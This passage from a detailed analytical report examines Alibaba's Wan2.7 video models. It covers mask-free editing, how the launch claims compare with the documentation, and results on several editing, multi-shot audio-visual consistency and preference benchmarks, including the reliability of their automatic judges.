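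The area also extends slightly beyond the mask, by a ratio of 0.05 unless the customer changes it. In an example from Alibaba Cloud's *General video editing* (2026), the prompt describes a lion in a suit. A mask that closely followed a person's head would leave no room for the lion's mane, so the customer would need a larger area.

The lion's prompt describes the finished scene, including the café's decor and the warm light on the lion, rather than the change to make. To change a cat to a dog this way, the customer would describe a dog in the cat's surroundings and use the mask to mark what to replace.

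The repainting function resembles the newer model's copying, but the customer can choose exactly what to extract from the clip:

- body movements and facial expressions
- body movements alone
- depth, which preserves the composition and the outlines of movement
- a sketch, which preserves the edges of things.

A strength setting from 0 to 1 controls how closely the result follows the source. In Alibaba's example, depth information from one clip guides a new clip of a steampunk car in a candy factory. These controls let someone copy a dancer's steps without her smile by selecting body movements alone. With Wan2.7, they have to ask for this in words, and the model may not follow the instruction.

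Some of the older model's functions have moved to other Wan2.7 models. For example, the image-to-video model can now continue a clip. Other functions have no documented equivalent. For example, the older model can generate what happened before a supplied clip, while Wan2.7's image-to-video model can only continue forwards. The older model can also extend each side of the picture by a chosen amount. Alibaba recommends the newer model to most customers but describes the older one as focused on masks and widening the picture, so there is still a reason to keep it.

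### What is gained and lost without a mask

The most obvious gain is convenience. *O-DisCo-Edit*, a paper on another editing system, points out that existing methods need different control signals for different edits, which complicates the model and makes it expensive to train. Wan2.7's customers can use one kind of input for every edit, and they can combine edits. A sample prompt in the manual gives a character a flashy outfit and adds a hat from a reference image.

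Some edits also don't fit a mask well. A mask drawn around the train would miss its reflection in the river, so the model would have to leave a reflection with no train above it. With an instruction, the model can change the reflection too. A new camera movement changes the entire picture, so a mask would have to cover all of it and couldn't protect any part.

Written instructions make it harder for customers to specify exactly where an edit should go. *CoT-Edit* (Liang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that text alone often fails to capture exact spatial relationships, so the target of an edit can be ambiguous. "Add chocolate to the cup" is clear when there is one cup, but if there are six identical cups on a moving tray, the customer has to write something like "the second cup from the left in the back row", and that description may stop being true when the tray turns. With a mask, they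 could mark the cup in one frame and let the system track it. *CoT-Edit* instead has a language model plan the edit and then guide the video model to the right place.

A written instruction also lacks the explicit boundary that a mask provides. With a mask, a customer can check an edit by comparing the original and edited clips outside the white area, where any large difference is an error. An instruction such as "keep everything else the same" doesn't specify where the edit should stop, and there is no setting to make the model follow it more strictly.

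Customers can restore some of this protection afterwards. In ordinary editing software, they can place the result over the original and mask out everything except the chocolate, so that the cup next to it comes from the original footage. This works best when the source is already 30 frames a second and the camera is still. If the model has shifted the cup by even a few pixels, the join will show. Masking doesn't help when the edit replaces the background or changes the camera movement, because too little of the original remains.

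### How the launch claims compare with the interface

When Alibaba Cloud launched the system, it listed things customers could change, from dialogue to the way a scene is filmed, and the guide has an example of each. "Any" dimension is still an exaggeration, because the editing model can't make a clip longer or return video above 1080p, and customers can't choose the frame rate.

The announcement mentions dozens of camera movements, 50 emotional expressions and thousands of style combinations, but the interface has no menu of these options, so customers have to write what they want. The guide shows two edits to camera movement, one change of expression and a handful of styles. Because the model takes open-ended instructions, it may well accept thousands of style descriptions, but this doesn't show how many of those styles it can produce reliably.

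Alibaba claimed, under a heading about editing and control, that an audio clip can change the weather in a video. This claim is the hardest to reconcile with the documentation, because an editing request accepts only a video, images and text. The guide's example of a weather edit, from cloudy to sunny, uses a written instruction.

Alibaba may have meant another model in the suite. A customer could give the image-to-video model a picture of a clear sky and a recording of thunder, and the model might generate a matching storm, but this would be a new video with none of the movement from an existing clip. Alternatively, the Wan website may have offered a feature that the API lacks. The closest option with the documented editing call is to mix thunder into the source clip's soundtrack before uploading it and ask for matching weather. Alibaba doesn't say whether the source's sound affects how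 the model changes the picture.

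## How well it follows complex editing instructions

Most of the examples in Alibaba's editing guide ask for one change, but customers often want several at once, such as a new background, different clothes and a steadier camera. *CoVEBench* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested ten editing models on requests of this kind and has the most detailed results so far for Wan2.7's editing. Some of the researchers work on Kling at Kuaishou, a competitor of Alibaba, but the test didn't include Kling.

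### How CoVEBench works

The researchers collected clips from two stock-footage sites and several research datasets. They removed near-duplicates and anything below 480p, shorter than 3 seconds or longer than 21. After a final human review, 416 clips remained.

The instructions cover seven kinds of edit: subject, background, camera, style, motion, position and special effects. These were combined in 83 ways, such as a new outfit with a new scene and a camera movement. For each clip, a language model received five of these combinations, chose the one that suited the clip best and wrote an instruction. People then removed unsuitable and repetitive instructions. The remaining 626 average 45 words and about three edits each, while those in most earlier benchmarks average about eight words.

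Each instruction has a checklist of about 16 questions, 9,990 in all. Language models drafted the questions, and six trained annotators corrected them and discarded about a third. Qwen3.5-122B, a language model that can interpret video, judges each system by answering the questions. Alibaba also makes Qwen, so one Alibaba model is grading another, though the same model grades every competitor.

The judge receives only the edited clip for some questions and both the edited and source clips for others. When a question offers two options, such as a cat or a dog, the judge can also answer that both are present. This catches edits that add the new thing without fully removing the old one.

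The scores fall into three groups:

- Instruction compliance covers whether the requested changes happened and whether they look natural. The strictest score, union accuracy, counts an edit as a success only if the judge gives the right answer to every question about it, of both kinds.
- Video quality covers how good the result looks, whatever the instruction was. Separate programs score its overall quality, its visual appeal, the smoothness of its motion, and technical faults such as blur and flicker.
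- For source fidelity, the judge gives each element that should stay the same a score from 1 to 10, and other programs compare the layout of frames, the paths of moving points and the appearance of objects.

### One instruction, thirteen questions

One of the benchmark's clips shows an espresso machine pouring two streams of coffee into a double-walled glass cup against a black background. The instruction is to change the background to a white wall, add a matching cup on each side, and fill both new cups with espresso and a layer of crema, the pale foam on top. Everything else must stay the same. Ten of the questions concern the edits:

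| Edit | Did it happen? | Does it look natural? |
|---|---|---|
| Side cups | Are there exactly three cups? Are they in a row? Are they all double-walled? | Is any cup floating or badly blurred? |
| Espresso | Are both side cups filled with espresso? Do both have crema? | Does the coffee in them stay still? Is the middle cup full without overflowing? Does the stream fall unnaturally? |
| Background | Is it white or black? | – |

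The other three questions compare the two clips to check the streams of coffee, the camera framing and the machine.

Suppose a model returns a handsome clip with a white wall and two new cups of coffee, but the new cups are single-walled and have no crema. Nothing floats, blurs or spills, so a viewer who hadn't read the instruction would see nothing wrong. The scores would be:

realism = 4/4 = 100%

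instruction following = 4/6 ≈ 67%

union accuracy = 1/3 ≈ 33%

Only the background edit passes every question. The espresso edit can score 100% on instruction following and still fail if the cups and crema are right but the middle cup fills to the brim without overflowing.

### Wan2.7's scores

The table compares Wan2.7 with HappyHorse 1.0, the only other commercial model tested, and with the best of the eight open models on each measure. Higher scores are better on all measures.

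| Group | Measure | Wan2.7 | HappyHorse 1.0 | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction compliance | Union accuracy (%) | 56.89 | 55.18 | 30.14 (OmniWeaving) |
| | Instruction following (%) | 82.02 | 76.54 | 57.18 (OmniWeaving) |
| | Realism of the edits (%) | 79.97 | 84.52 | 61.75 (OmniWeaving) |
| Video quality | Overall quality | 4.407 | 4.388 | 3.921 (Ditto) |
| | Visual appeal | 5.077 | 5.070 | 5.037 (VACE) |
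| | Smoothness of motion | 0.692 | 0.710 | 0.709 (OmniWeaving) |
| | Technical quality | 18.223 | 18.414 | 15.649 (Kiwi) |
| Source fidelity | Judge's preservation score | 87.90 | 92.73 | 86.13 (Lucy) |
| | Frame layout (SSIM) | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.762 (Lucy) |
| | Paths of motion | 0.896 | 0.886 | 0.958 (VACE) |
| | Unchanged objects | 0.815 | 0.823 | 0.834 (Lucy) |

Wan2.7 has the highest union accuracy, nearly twice that of the best open model. Even so, 43% of its edits had at least one fault that the checklist caught. The score counts edits individually, and a customer who asks for three changes usually needs all three. If successes were independent, the chance of three in a row would be

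0.569³ ≈ 0.18

or fewer than one request in five. Failures probably cluster in the difficult clips, which would make the true figure somewhat higher.

Wan2.7's 1.7-point lead over HappyHorse in union accuracy could easily be chance, since the benchmark has roughly 1,900 edits and a score near 57% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The models differed more in how they reached their similar totals. Wan2.7 made more of the requested changes, while HappyHorse's changes looked more natural and did less damage to the rest of the clip.

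Wan2.7's preservation score of 87.90 corresponds to an average of about 8.8 out of 10. On the judge's scale, an 8 means a slight distortion that viewers would notice only in a careful comparison, and a 9 is nearly perfect. But the average can be this high even if a few clips are badly damaged.

The other fidelity scores are harder to interpret, because a model can do well on them by changing very little. Lucy is far ahead of Wan2.7 on frame layout, but it got only 51% of the instruction-following questions right. VACE, Alibaba's earlier system, preserved motion best but got 23% of those questions right. The benchmark put VACE at a disadvantage by supplying no masks or control signals.

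Some source clips are also longer than Wan2.7's ten-second limit. Wu and colleagues list frame limits only for the open models, so it isn't clear whether they shortened these clips for Wan2.7 or left them out.

### Where the edits fail

In one difficult example, a man sits on a balcony with a laptop. The instruction is to have him stand up and lean against a pillar, move him to the far left, remove the laptop and keep the camera still. Wan2.7 didn't clearly show him standing or keep the camera completely still, and it left ghostly traces around him as he moved. HappyHorse moved him to the left but also failed to make him stand and lean. Most of the open models mainly blurred or damaged the clip.

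The example combines several of the hardest edits. Wu and colleagues found that changes to subjects, motion and the camera were harder than changes to backgrounds and style, even for the commercial models. OmniWeaving's union accuracy was 88% for style and 80% for backgrounds, but only 28% for motion and 20% for the camera. One likely reason is that many different results can satisfy a request for a new style or background, while a request for a man to lean against a particular pillar is met only if he ends up at that pillar.

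The researchers also classified the errors in 100 edits from each of five models. They reported that commercial models often broke the laws of physics or blended new objects in badly, so that the objects looked like stickers. Wan2.7 was the only commercial model of the five, so this finding is about Wan2.7 alone. It doesn't show that the open models handle physics better, because a model that fails to add an object can't get that object's physics wrong.

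Sending the changes one at a time made the results worse when the researchers tried it, lowering union accuracy from 30.6% to 23.7%. Later edits overwrote earlier ones, and faults built up with each step. The researchers don't name the model they used, but the scores are close to OmniWeaving's, and a stronger model might lose less accuracy. Wan2.7's customers would also have to pay for every step, and the clip would be compressed each time. It seems better to send the whole instruction first and use a second request only for whatever is missing.

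Other commercial models have similar trouble with combined edits. *CoinVE-200K* (2026) describes a test in which Seedance 2.0 and Kling O3 both failed to remove yellow corn kernels from a bowl. Kling changed their colour instead, and removed a purple glass cup that should have stayed. The test didn't include Wan2.7.

### What VEFX-Bench found about other models

In *VEFX-Bench*, which came out two months before CoVEBench, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had people grade 5,049 edited videos from 1 to 4 on instruction following, rendering quality and "edit exclusivity", their term for source fidelity. They then trained a model to predict these grades and used it to score ten editing systems on 300 pairs of clips and instructions.

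Wan2.7 wasn't one of the ten. Alibaba's main entry was Wan2.6, which finished eighth overall, while VACE finished last. Wan2.6 could also edit clips from free-form written instructions, but Wan2.7 has a separate editing model, wan2.7-videoedit, so Wan2.6's result doesn't show how that model would have done.

The scoring method is still useful, because it prevents attractive failures from earning high marks. For each clip, the researchers convert the three grades to a scale from 0 to 1:

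i = (instruction following − 1)/3

r = (rendering quality − 1)/3

e = (edit exclusivity − 1)/3

They then multiply them, counting instruction following twice:

score = 1 + 3 · (i² · r · e)^(1/4)

If the model is told to turn an apple into a banana and returns the clip unchanged, it gets 1 for instruction following and 4 for each of the other grades. An ordinary average would be 3 out of 4. In the formula, i is zero, so the product is zero and the score is 1, the lowest possible. A poor attempt that earned 2 for instruction following and 4 for each of the others would score 2.7, compared with an average of 3.3.

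Nine of the ten systems scored between 3.2 and 3.6 for rendering quality, so that measure hardly separated them. Scores ranged more widely for instruction following, from 2.0 to 3.0, and for edit exclusivity, from 1.2 to 3.4. Human graders likewise gave 79% of the edited videos a 3 or 4 for rendering quality, but gave 41% the lowest grade for instruction following. Most editing systems can produce a clip that looks good, and the better ones are better mainly at making the right change and leaving the rest alone. The two commercial models in CoVEBench differ by less than half a percent in overall quality, but by about five points in instruction following and in preservation.

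### How often automatic judges agree with people

To check their judge, Wu and colleagues had people answer the same questions about 100 edits from Wan2.7 and Kiwi. The answers matched more than 93% of the time. Some matches would happen by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

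Gao and colleagues tested the same judge, Qwen3.5-122B, on their human-graded videos, and it did much worse. They measured this by rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge puts the videos in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For instruction following, it scored only 0.38, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.73 and the researchers' own specialised model scored 0.75.

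The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Gao and colleagues asked for a grade from 1 to 4, which requires the judge to find every part of the instruction, check each one and decide how serious the faults are. The CoVEBench checklist breaks the instruction into specific questions in advance, and a question like "Are there exactly three cups?" is much easier to answer than how well the model followed the whole instruction. The checklist is probably the main reason to trust CoVEBench's results, since the judge alone isn't especially good.

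The judge agrees with a person on 93% of questions, but union accuracy depends on several answers at once. If an edit has four questions and the judge's errors are independent, it has about a 75% chance (0.93⁴) of agreeing with a person on all four. Errors in both directions partly cancel out when averaged over many edits, so the overall scores are more reliable than the verdict on any one clip.

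Human graders don't always agree with one another either. When a second group regraded 550 of the videos for Gao and colleagues, its grades matched the first group's exactly 75% of the time for instruction following and 72% of the time for edit exclusivity. More than 90% of the time, the two groups' grades were within one point of each other.

Automatic judges also have some specific blind spots:

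- Short faults can fall between the frames they examine. CoVEBench's overall quality score uses ten frames, while a ten-second clip from Wan2.7 has 300.
- The CoVEBench judge ignores sound. The benchmark therefore can't show whether Wan2.7 can rewrite a line of dialogue and keep the speaker's voice, one of Alibaba's main claims.
- Some of the rules are lenient. For certain questions, the judge must count even a blurry outline as a visible object, and for others it must tolerate small departures from real physics.
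- Small distortions are hard for language models to detect. ByteDance's researchers warn of this in *Bernini* (Bernini Team, 2026) and treat their own automatic scores for visual quality as a rough guide only.

### A competitor's test and people's votes

The paper on Bernini, ByteDance's system for generating and editing video, compares it with Wan2.7 on a new benchmark. The benchmark has 300 test cases, some of which involve editing with a reference image. GPT-5.4 scored the results from 1 to 5.

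For edits from text alone, Wan2.7 and Bernini scored almost the same on instruction following (3.57 and 3.60). Bernini scored much higher on source fidelity (3.65 to 3.11), which gave it the better overall score (3.49 to 3.30). Wan2.7 beat Kling O3 on every measure, though only narrowly on source fidelity. These results and the HappyHorse comparison suggest that Wan2.7's main weakness against its closest competitors is that it changes parts of the clip that should stay the same.

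When the user supplies a reference image, however, Wan2.7 scored higher than Bernini, with 3.58 to 3.55 overall and 3.48 to 3.24 on source fidelity. ByteDance writes that Bernini has the best source fidelity here too, but its own table contradicts this. A reference image may help Wan2.7 by showing exactly what to add.

ByteDance also had people choose between pairs of edited videos without limiting the kind of instruction. The results produce a rating for each model, like those for chess players:

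| Model | Rating | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 1080 | 1020–1150 |
| Bernini | 1044 | 986–1105 |
| Wan2.7 | 1034 | 970–1097 |
| Grok Imagine | 964 | 906–1019 |
| Kling 3 Omni | 878 | 810–933 |

Wan2.7's rating is based on only 71 comparisons, and its range overlaps with those of the two models above it. It won 9 of 16 comparisons against Bernini, 5 of 19 against HappyHorse, 9 of 10 against xAI's Grok Imagine, and 17 of 26, with one tie, against Kling. Voters saw Bernini's videos at 480p and the others at 720p, which probably put Bernini at a disadvantage.

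A larger public vote may have put Wan2.7 first. According to a news item, *Alibaba's Wan2.7 Video Generation Model Tops DesignArena Rankings, Significantly Outperforms Grok Imagine*, it led the video-editing ranking on Design Arena, a website where users vote on AI-generated work. Its rating was 1334, and Grok Imagine was second with 1266. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 68 points means winning about 60% of votes:

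1 / (1 + 10^(−68/400)) ≈ 0.60

That is a clear lead but less decisive than "significantly outperforms" suggests. The item gives no margin of error, and the ranking dates from soon after Wan2.7's release.

By August 2026, Wan3.0 was first in another public ranking of editing models, with a rating of 1,189 from 5,225 votes, according to Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 Tops the Video Edit Arena*. This rating can't be compared directly with Wan2.7's, because the two come from different websites, with different scales and opponents. Voters also tend to favour edits that look good at a glance. Someone comparing two versions of the espresso clip could easily choose the prettier one without noticing that its cups have no crema.

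## How well it holds characters and sound together across shots

CoVEBench covers only editing and does not test sound. *CAST-BENCH* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed test of how well Wan2.7 keeps characters and voices consistent in a story generated from text. It compares twelve video generators, nine of which can make clips with several shots.

### How CAST-Bench works

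CAST-Bench has 900 prompts, 100 for each of nine kinds of sound: speech, other human sounds such as coughs and laughs, animals, objects, actions, ambient sound, instruments, background music and sound effects. A single shot is specified in 439 prompts, and the other 461 specify between two and nine. Almost two thirds of the multi-shot prompts specify four or five shots, and only eight specify nine.

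One three-shot prompt follows a cricket from a garden to a living room at dusk. In the first shot, the cricket chirps on a leaf while a tabby cat stalks nearby, a crow caws from a lamppost and a mouse squeaks once under the porch step. A model could generate all the visuals correctly and still leave out the squeak, or play the caw while the crow's beak is closed.

To make such faults easier to find, the researchers started each prompt as a structured list of the characters, the sounds and the shot where each one belongs. GPT-5.5 filled in the list within fixed categories and then rewrote it as ordinary prose. The video model receives only the prose, while the automatic judges can also use the list.

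Each model generated three clips per prompt. Wan2.7's were about ten seconds long, at 720p. The benchmark combines 18 measures into an overall score out of 100. Five of them count for 10% each: face consistency, audio quality, the presence of the requested sounds, the match between speakers and lines, and the wording of the dialogue. The other 13 share the remaining 50% equally.

### Checking where a sound comes from

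Several of the measures deal with whether the right sound comes from the right source at the right time:

- For each requested sound, Qwen3-Omni, an Alibaba model that can interpret audio, answers whether the sound is audible.
- A program called Synchformer estimates the time gap between a sound and the visible event that should cause it.
- To check the speakers, Qwen3-Omni writes a transcript that labels each voice in order of appearance. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3-VL, compares the transcript with the cast and dialogue in the prompt. It gives 1 to 5 for identifying the speakers and 1 to 5 for giving each line to the right one, so the total runs from 2 to 10.
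- To check the words, a speech recogniser transcribes the clip and a program counts the errors.

The last of these uses the formula

line correctness = max(0, 1 − errors / words in the script)

where an error is a word that is wrong, missing or added. If a ten-word line has one wrong word and three missing ones, it scores 0.6.

In the speaker check, a single serious error, such as a man speaking a woman's line, limits that part of the score to 3 out of 5.

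The check is weaker for sounds other than speech, because only speech gets a real test of its source. The researchers call the timing measure "Sound-Source Match", but they acknowledge that it doesn't verify which thing made the sound. If a scene has two dogs and the wrong one barks, the clip still contains a bark, and the timing may still be perfect.

### From one shot to nine

Liu and colleagues break down the scores for three of the models by number of shots. The last column is the nine-shot score divided by the one-shot score, which for Wan2.7 is 56.79/70.43 ≈ 0.81.

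| Model | One shot | Average of all multi-shot prompts | Nine shots | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 78.03 | 72.1 | 69.97 | 90% |
| Wan2.7 | 70.43 | 59.8 | 56.79 | 81% |
| Kling 3.0 | 68.74 | 57.9 | 53.37 | 78% |

Wan2.7's score drops much more than Seedance's and slightly less than Kling's. For all three, the largest drop comes between one shot and two, and after that the scores go up and down by smaller amounts. Most of Wan2.7's multi-shot clips have four or five shots, and their average is only three points above the nine-shot score but more than ten below the one-shot score. Cutting the detective story from five shots to four therefore probably wouldn't help much.

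The nine-shot scores are the least certain because they come from only eight prompts. The one-shot and multi-shot scores also come from different prompts and slightly different formulas. Across the nine models, the average gap between one-shot and multi-shot scores is 10.7 points, and about 2.2 of those points come from a single measure, the timing of lip movements. The ranking of the three models still seems reliable, because it stayed the same when the researchers used only a quarter of the prompts, and every score changed by less than three points.

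Some of the drop may also come from overcrowded scripts. The clips last about ten seconds however many shots they have, so a nine-shot story is as rushed as Alibaba's nine-panel forest adventure. In one three-shot prompt, an angry executive has a 23-word speech in the first shot, which would take about nine seconds at an ordinary speaking rate and leave about one second for the other two shots. No model could have performed that script well, but competing models face the same problem, so the comparison between them is still useful.

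### How far human raters agreed

Three people independently scored 50 clips from each model, and the researchers compared their average with the automatic scores. For the overall score, the rank correlation was 0.83 for single-shot clips and 0.78 for multi-shot ones. It varied more between individual measures:

| Measure | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Right speaker for each line | 0.87 |
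| Timing of sounds | 0.77 |
| Plausible motion | 0.60 |

The speaker scores are therefore the most reliable of the three, and the motion scores need some caution. Liu and colleagues don't report how closely the three people agreed, so it is hard to tell whether the judge is poor at assessing motion or people disagree about it.

These are Wan2.7's main results, with the multi-shot scores of the other two models for comparison. Higher is better except in the last two rows.

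| Measure | Wan2.7, one shot | Wan2.7, several shots | Seedance 2.0, several shots | Kling 3.0, several shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent faces (0–100) | 33.8 | 43.3 | 59.5 | 37.8 |
| Stable appearance of the subject (0–1) | 0.816 | 0.922 | 0.920 | 0.913 |
| Characters fit their descriptions (0–1) | 0.922 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.714 |
| Plausible motion (0–1) | 0.937 | 0.632 | 0.783 | 0.530 |
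| Requested sounds present (0–1) | 0.708 | 0.537 | 0.613 | 0.394 |
| Right speaker for each line (2–10) | 7.52 | 4.98 | 5.94 | 5.12 |
| Correct words (0–1) | 0.749 | 0.343 | 0.589 | 0.471 |
| Gap between sound and event (seconds) | 0.312 | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.177 |
| Gap between lips and speech (frames of 40 ms) | 3.6 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |

Part of the fall in plausible motion may come from the questions used to score it. The judge checks whether the movement in each shot is natural, physically possible, smooth and complete, and whether the moving subject stays in one piece. An action that lasts only a second or two before a cut can easily fail on completeness, even if the customer wanted the cut there. Wan2.7 came fifth of the nine models on this measure.

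### Do characters look the same after a cut?

Wan2.7 has the highest score of the nine for stable appearance, but this may be only limited support for Alibaba's claim of consistent characters. The program compares each frame with the first frame and the one before it, apparently within each shot, so a video might not lose any points if a detective's coat turned from black to brown at a cut. The score is also better with several shots than with one, because shorter shots leave less time for a character to change.

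The face measure is more relevant. It groups all the faces in a clip into identities, then checks whether the clip has the right number of people and whether each face stays the same. Wan2.7 came third with 43.3, behind Seedance 2.0 and the newer Seedance 2.5. Its score on single-shot clips is even lower, although they contain no cuts, so the low score doesn't mean that most characters turned into someone else. The measure is safer for comparing models than for judging any one of them.

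A better test of cuts comes from Wei, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MSAVBench*, which appeared in May. Several of them work at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, so Wan2.7's good results there deserve some caution. The benchmark has 286 prompts with 2 to 15 shots each, and 7.7 on average. Its results for the same three models are:

| Measure | Wan2.7 | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent appearance across shots | 0.803 | 0.808 | 0.856 |
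| Consistent layout across shots | 0.680 | 0.809 | 0.741 |
| Coherent story | 0.822 | 0.816 | 0.796 |
| Same voice across shots | 0.641 | 0.573 | 0.657 |
| Speech fits the visible speaker | 0.661 | 0.578 | 0.606 |
| Word error rate (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Gap between sound and picture, in seconds (lower is better) | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Overall (0–100) | 72.26 | 75.92 | 72.25 |

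The appearance score combines comparisons of the main subject, background, style, lighting and colour between shots. Wan2.7 scores level with Seedance and below Kling. Neither benchmark scores clothing separately or measures how often it changes colour.

Wan2.7 does worse on layout, which covers the main subject's position, size and direction from one shot to the next. For example, the detective in the story might walk towards the right in the street and then enter the building from the wrong side. Viewers would still recognise him, but the two shots wouldn't fit together.

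Wei and colleagues also tested how closely characters match supplied references, using a program that scores the similarity of two faces or voices. The Wan reference model scored highest of three systems on faces (0.368 to HappyHorse's 0.244) and voices (0.657 to 0.545). HappyHorse was slightly better on general appearance (0.259 to 0.208). Without a score for two real photographs of the same person in different settings, it isn't clear whether 0.368 is close enough for viewers to accept the likeness.

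Alibaba's claim about appearance is therefore reasonable, if not exceptional. Neither benchmark tests the more specific claim about five characters. More than a tenth of MSAVBench's prompts have five or more subjects at once, but its published scores don't separate them from the rest.

### Voices and speech

Wan2.7's CAST-Bench results are much worse for speech. Its speaker score falls from 7.52 to 4.98 when a video has several shots, the second lowest of the nine models. The score has two parts, so 4.98 is an average of about 2.5 for each. Under the judge's rules for assigning lines, a 3 can mean that about a third of the lines went to the wrong speaker, and a 2 that more than half did. Missing or badly garbled lines also lower the score, so not every failure is a mix-up between characters.

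The words themselves are a bigger problem. Wan2.7-Video's line correctness was 0.343, the worst result of the nine and equivalent to about 66 errors for every 100 words in the script. This is partly because of long speeches, which the researchers found models tended to cut off. But Seedance 2.5 scored 0.715 on the same prompts.

Cuts caused more trouble than extra speakers. In the prompts about speech, the researchers averaged the audio measures separately for scenes with one speaker and scenes with more:

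| Wan2.7's audio score (0–100) | One speaker | More than one |
|---|---|---|
| One shot | 70.58 | 65.06 |
| Several shots | 49.40 | 46.73 |

Going from one shot to several lowers Wan2.7's scores by 18 to 21 points, while adding speakers lowers them by 3 to 6. The other models show the same pattern, but Wan2.7 has the lowest multi-shot scores in both columns. Multi-shot video is therefore risky even with a single narrator.

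When characters are supposed to talk at the same time, the models usually have them speak in turn, leave out one of the lines, or show both characters mouthing the same words. Background sound also tends to fade or disappear when someone speaks. The researchers describe these as general faults and don't say how often each model made them.

Wan2.7's results are much better on MSAVBench. Its word error rate of 0.49 is the lowest of the five commercial models, and its score for matching speech to the visible speaker is the highest of all sixteen systems in the main comparison. That score measures how much the time a character's mouth is moving overlaps with the time the matching voice is heard.

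It isn't clear why the two benchmarks disagree. The scripts in MSAVBench assume 15 seconds by default, which leaves more time for speech. The tests also use different speech recognisers, and their prompts differ in language and amount of dialogue. Alibaba's involvement in one benchmark may matter too, although Alibaba models also judged the speech in the other. Even an error rate of 0.49 means about one error for every two words, so customers should check every line whichever benchmark is more accurate.

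In both benchmarks, Wan2.7's sound was often out of time with the picture. The average gap was 0.43 seconds in one and 0.317 seconds in the other, or roughly 10 to 13 frames at 30 frames a second. Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 did better in both. A gap of that size would be noticeable when a door slams, and worse when someone speaks in close-up.

Wei and colleagues separately measured whether a character's voice sounds the same after a cut by converting the speech in each shot into numbers that describe its timbre and comparing them. Wan2.7 scored 0.641, between Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0, while HappyHorse scored highest of the commercial models at 0.673. Here too there is no comparison figure for a real actor recorded in several scenes. Wan2.7 is competitive at keeping a voice the same, but Alibaba's claim that each character has their own consistent voice is harder to accept if lines may be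 spoken in the wrong character's voice.

### Does the story make sense?

To test the plot, Wei and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen3.5 answer yes-or-no questions about frames from the whole clip. The questions cover the order of events, whether causes lead to effects, and whether the story is complete. Wan2.7 scored 82%. The five commercial models all scored between 80% and 85%, with OpenAI's Sora 2 first, so they don't differ much on plot.

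The judge's ranking of ten systems on this measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking by human experts. The correlation was only 0.60 when the same model gave a single score for the plot instead of answering specific questions. As with the checklists for editing, what the judge is asked seems to matter more than which model is the judge.

A clip can tell a sensible story and still not have the shots that the customer asked for. CAST-Bench measures this with

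shot score = max(0, 1 − |shots made − shots requested| / shots requested)

so a model that makes four shots instead of five scores 0.8. Wan2.7 averaged 0.894, about the same as Seedance 2.0 (0.885) and far ahead of Kling 3.0 (0.680). Removing the old multi-shot setting doesn't seem to have left Wan2.7 unable to count. But the formula doesn't check whether each cut comes at the right time, and a clip with the right number of shots can still have the wrong events in them.

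The overall score in MSAVBench also depends on the number of shots:

overall score = average of eleven scores × (valid shots / requested shots)

A model that delivers only four of five shots therefore loses a fifth of its score. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *MSBench* that multiplying scores in this way can hide opposite faults, such as producing good shots but leaving some out, or producing every shot but doing it badly.

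By this measure, longer stories are hardly worse than short ones:

| Model | Up to 4 shots | 5–10 shots | 11–15 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 77.7 | 75.3 | 76.0 |
| Wan2.7 | 73.5 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| Kling 3.0 | 73.5 | 72.3 | 70.0 |

Wan2.7's score on the longest stories is 98% of its score on the shortest, compared with 81% in CAST-Bench. The two results are more consistent than they seem, because every prompt here has at least two shots. The table therefore leaves out the step from one shot to two, where the CAST-Bench scores fell most. Adding more cuts after the first does much less harm.

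Generating each shot separately avoids cuts inside a clip. Wei and colleagues tried this with LTX-2.3, an open model that makes only single shots. They used Wan2.7-Image to draw a picture for every shot, had LTX-2.3 animate each one, and joined the results. This scored 72.6, slightly more than Wan2.7 scored when it generated the whole story at once. Without the pictures, LTX-2.3 scored 64.4. A Wan2.7 customer could do the same with the image-to-video model, though nobody has published a test of that combination.

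### From one clip to the next

Alibaba may also mean "cross-video consistency" to cover separate clips. The best evidence on that is in *Any Time, Any Space*, where Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built long stories out of short clips with four generators, first by simply extending the footage and then with their own memory system.

The system's memory holds a three-dimensional map of each place and a record of earlier events. When the story returns to a room, the system draws the room from the new camera position and gives the generator that picture as a guide. It also checks each finished clip before adding anything to the memory, so that a badly drawn room doesn't spoil later scenes. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how well people, appearance and scenes stay the same across shots.

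| Generator | Extending the footage | With the memory system |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 0.418 | 0.547 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 0.408 | 0.540 |
| Wan3.0 | 0.401 | 0.584 |
| Wan2.7 | 0.348 | 0.486 |

Wan2.7 ranks last either way. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.03, so its gap to Wan3.0 when extending footage could be partly due to chance, but its gap to the memory system is too large for that. On this reading, Alibaba's claim is weak.

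The memory system improved Wan2.7's score by about 40%, putting it ahead of all three competitors without one. For a longer film, the choice among these generators may matter less than how carefully the customer stores and reuses pictures of people and places.

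## Tests of visual reasoning, step-by-step control and viewer preference

In August, *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine video models could show a task being done correctly. A clip can fail at this even if its characters are consistent and its sound is well timed. In each test, the model receives a picture and a prompt, and must generate a video in which something in the picture completes a task. The benchmark has 27 tasks and 810 test cases at three levels of difficulty. Because every case starts from a picture, Wan2.7's results are for its image-to-video model.

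### A maze and a beach bag

In one task, a toy car is in a maze of low white walls, seen from above. The car has to drive along the corridors, turn at the junctions and stop on a red square. It must not cross, climb or jump a wall, and the maze and the camera must stay unchanged.

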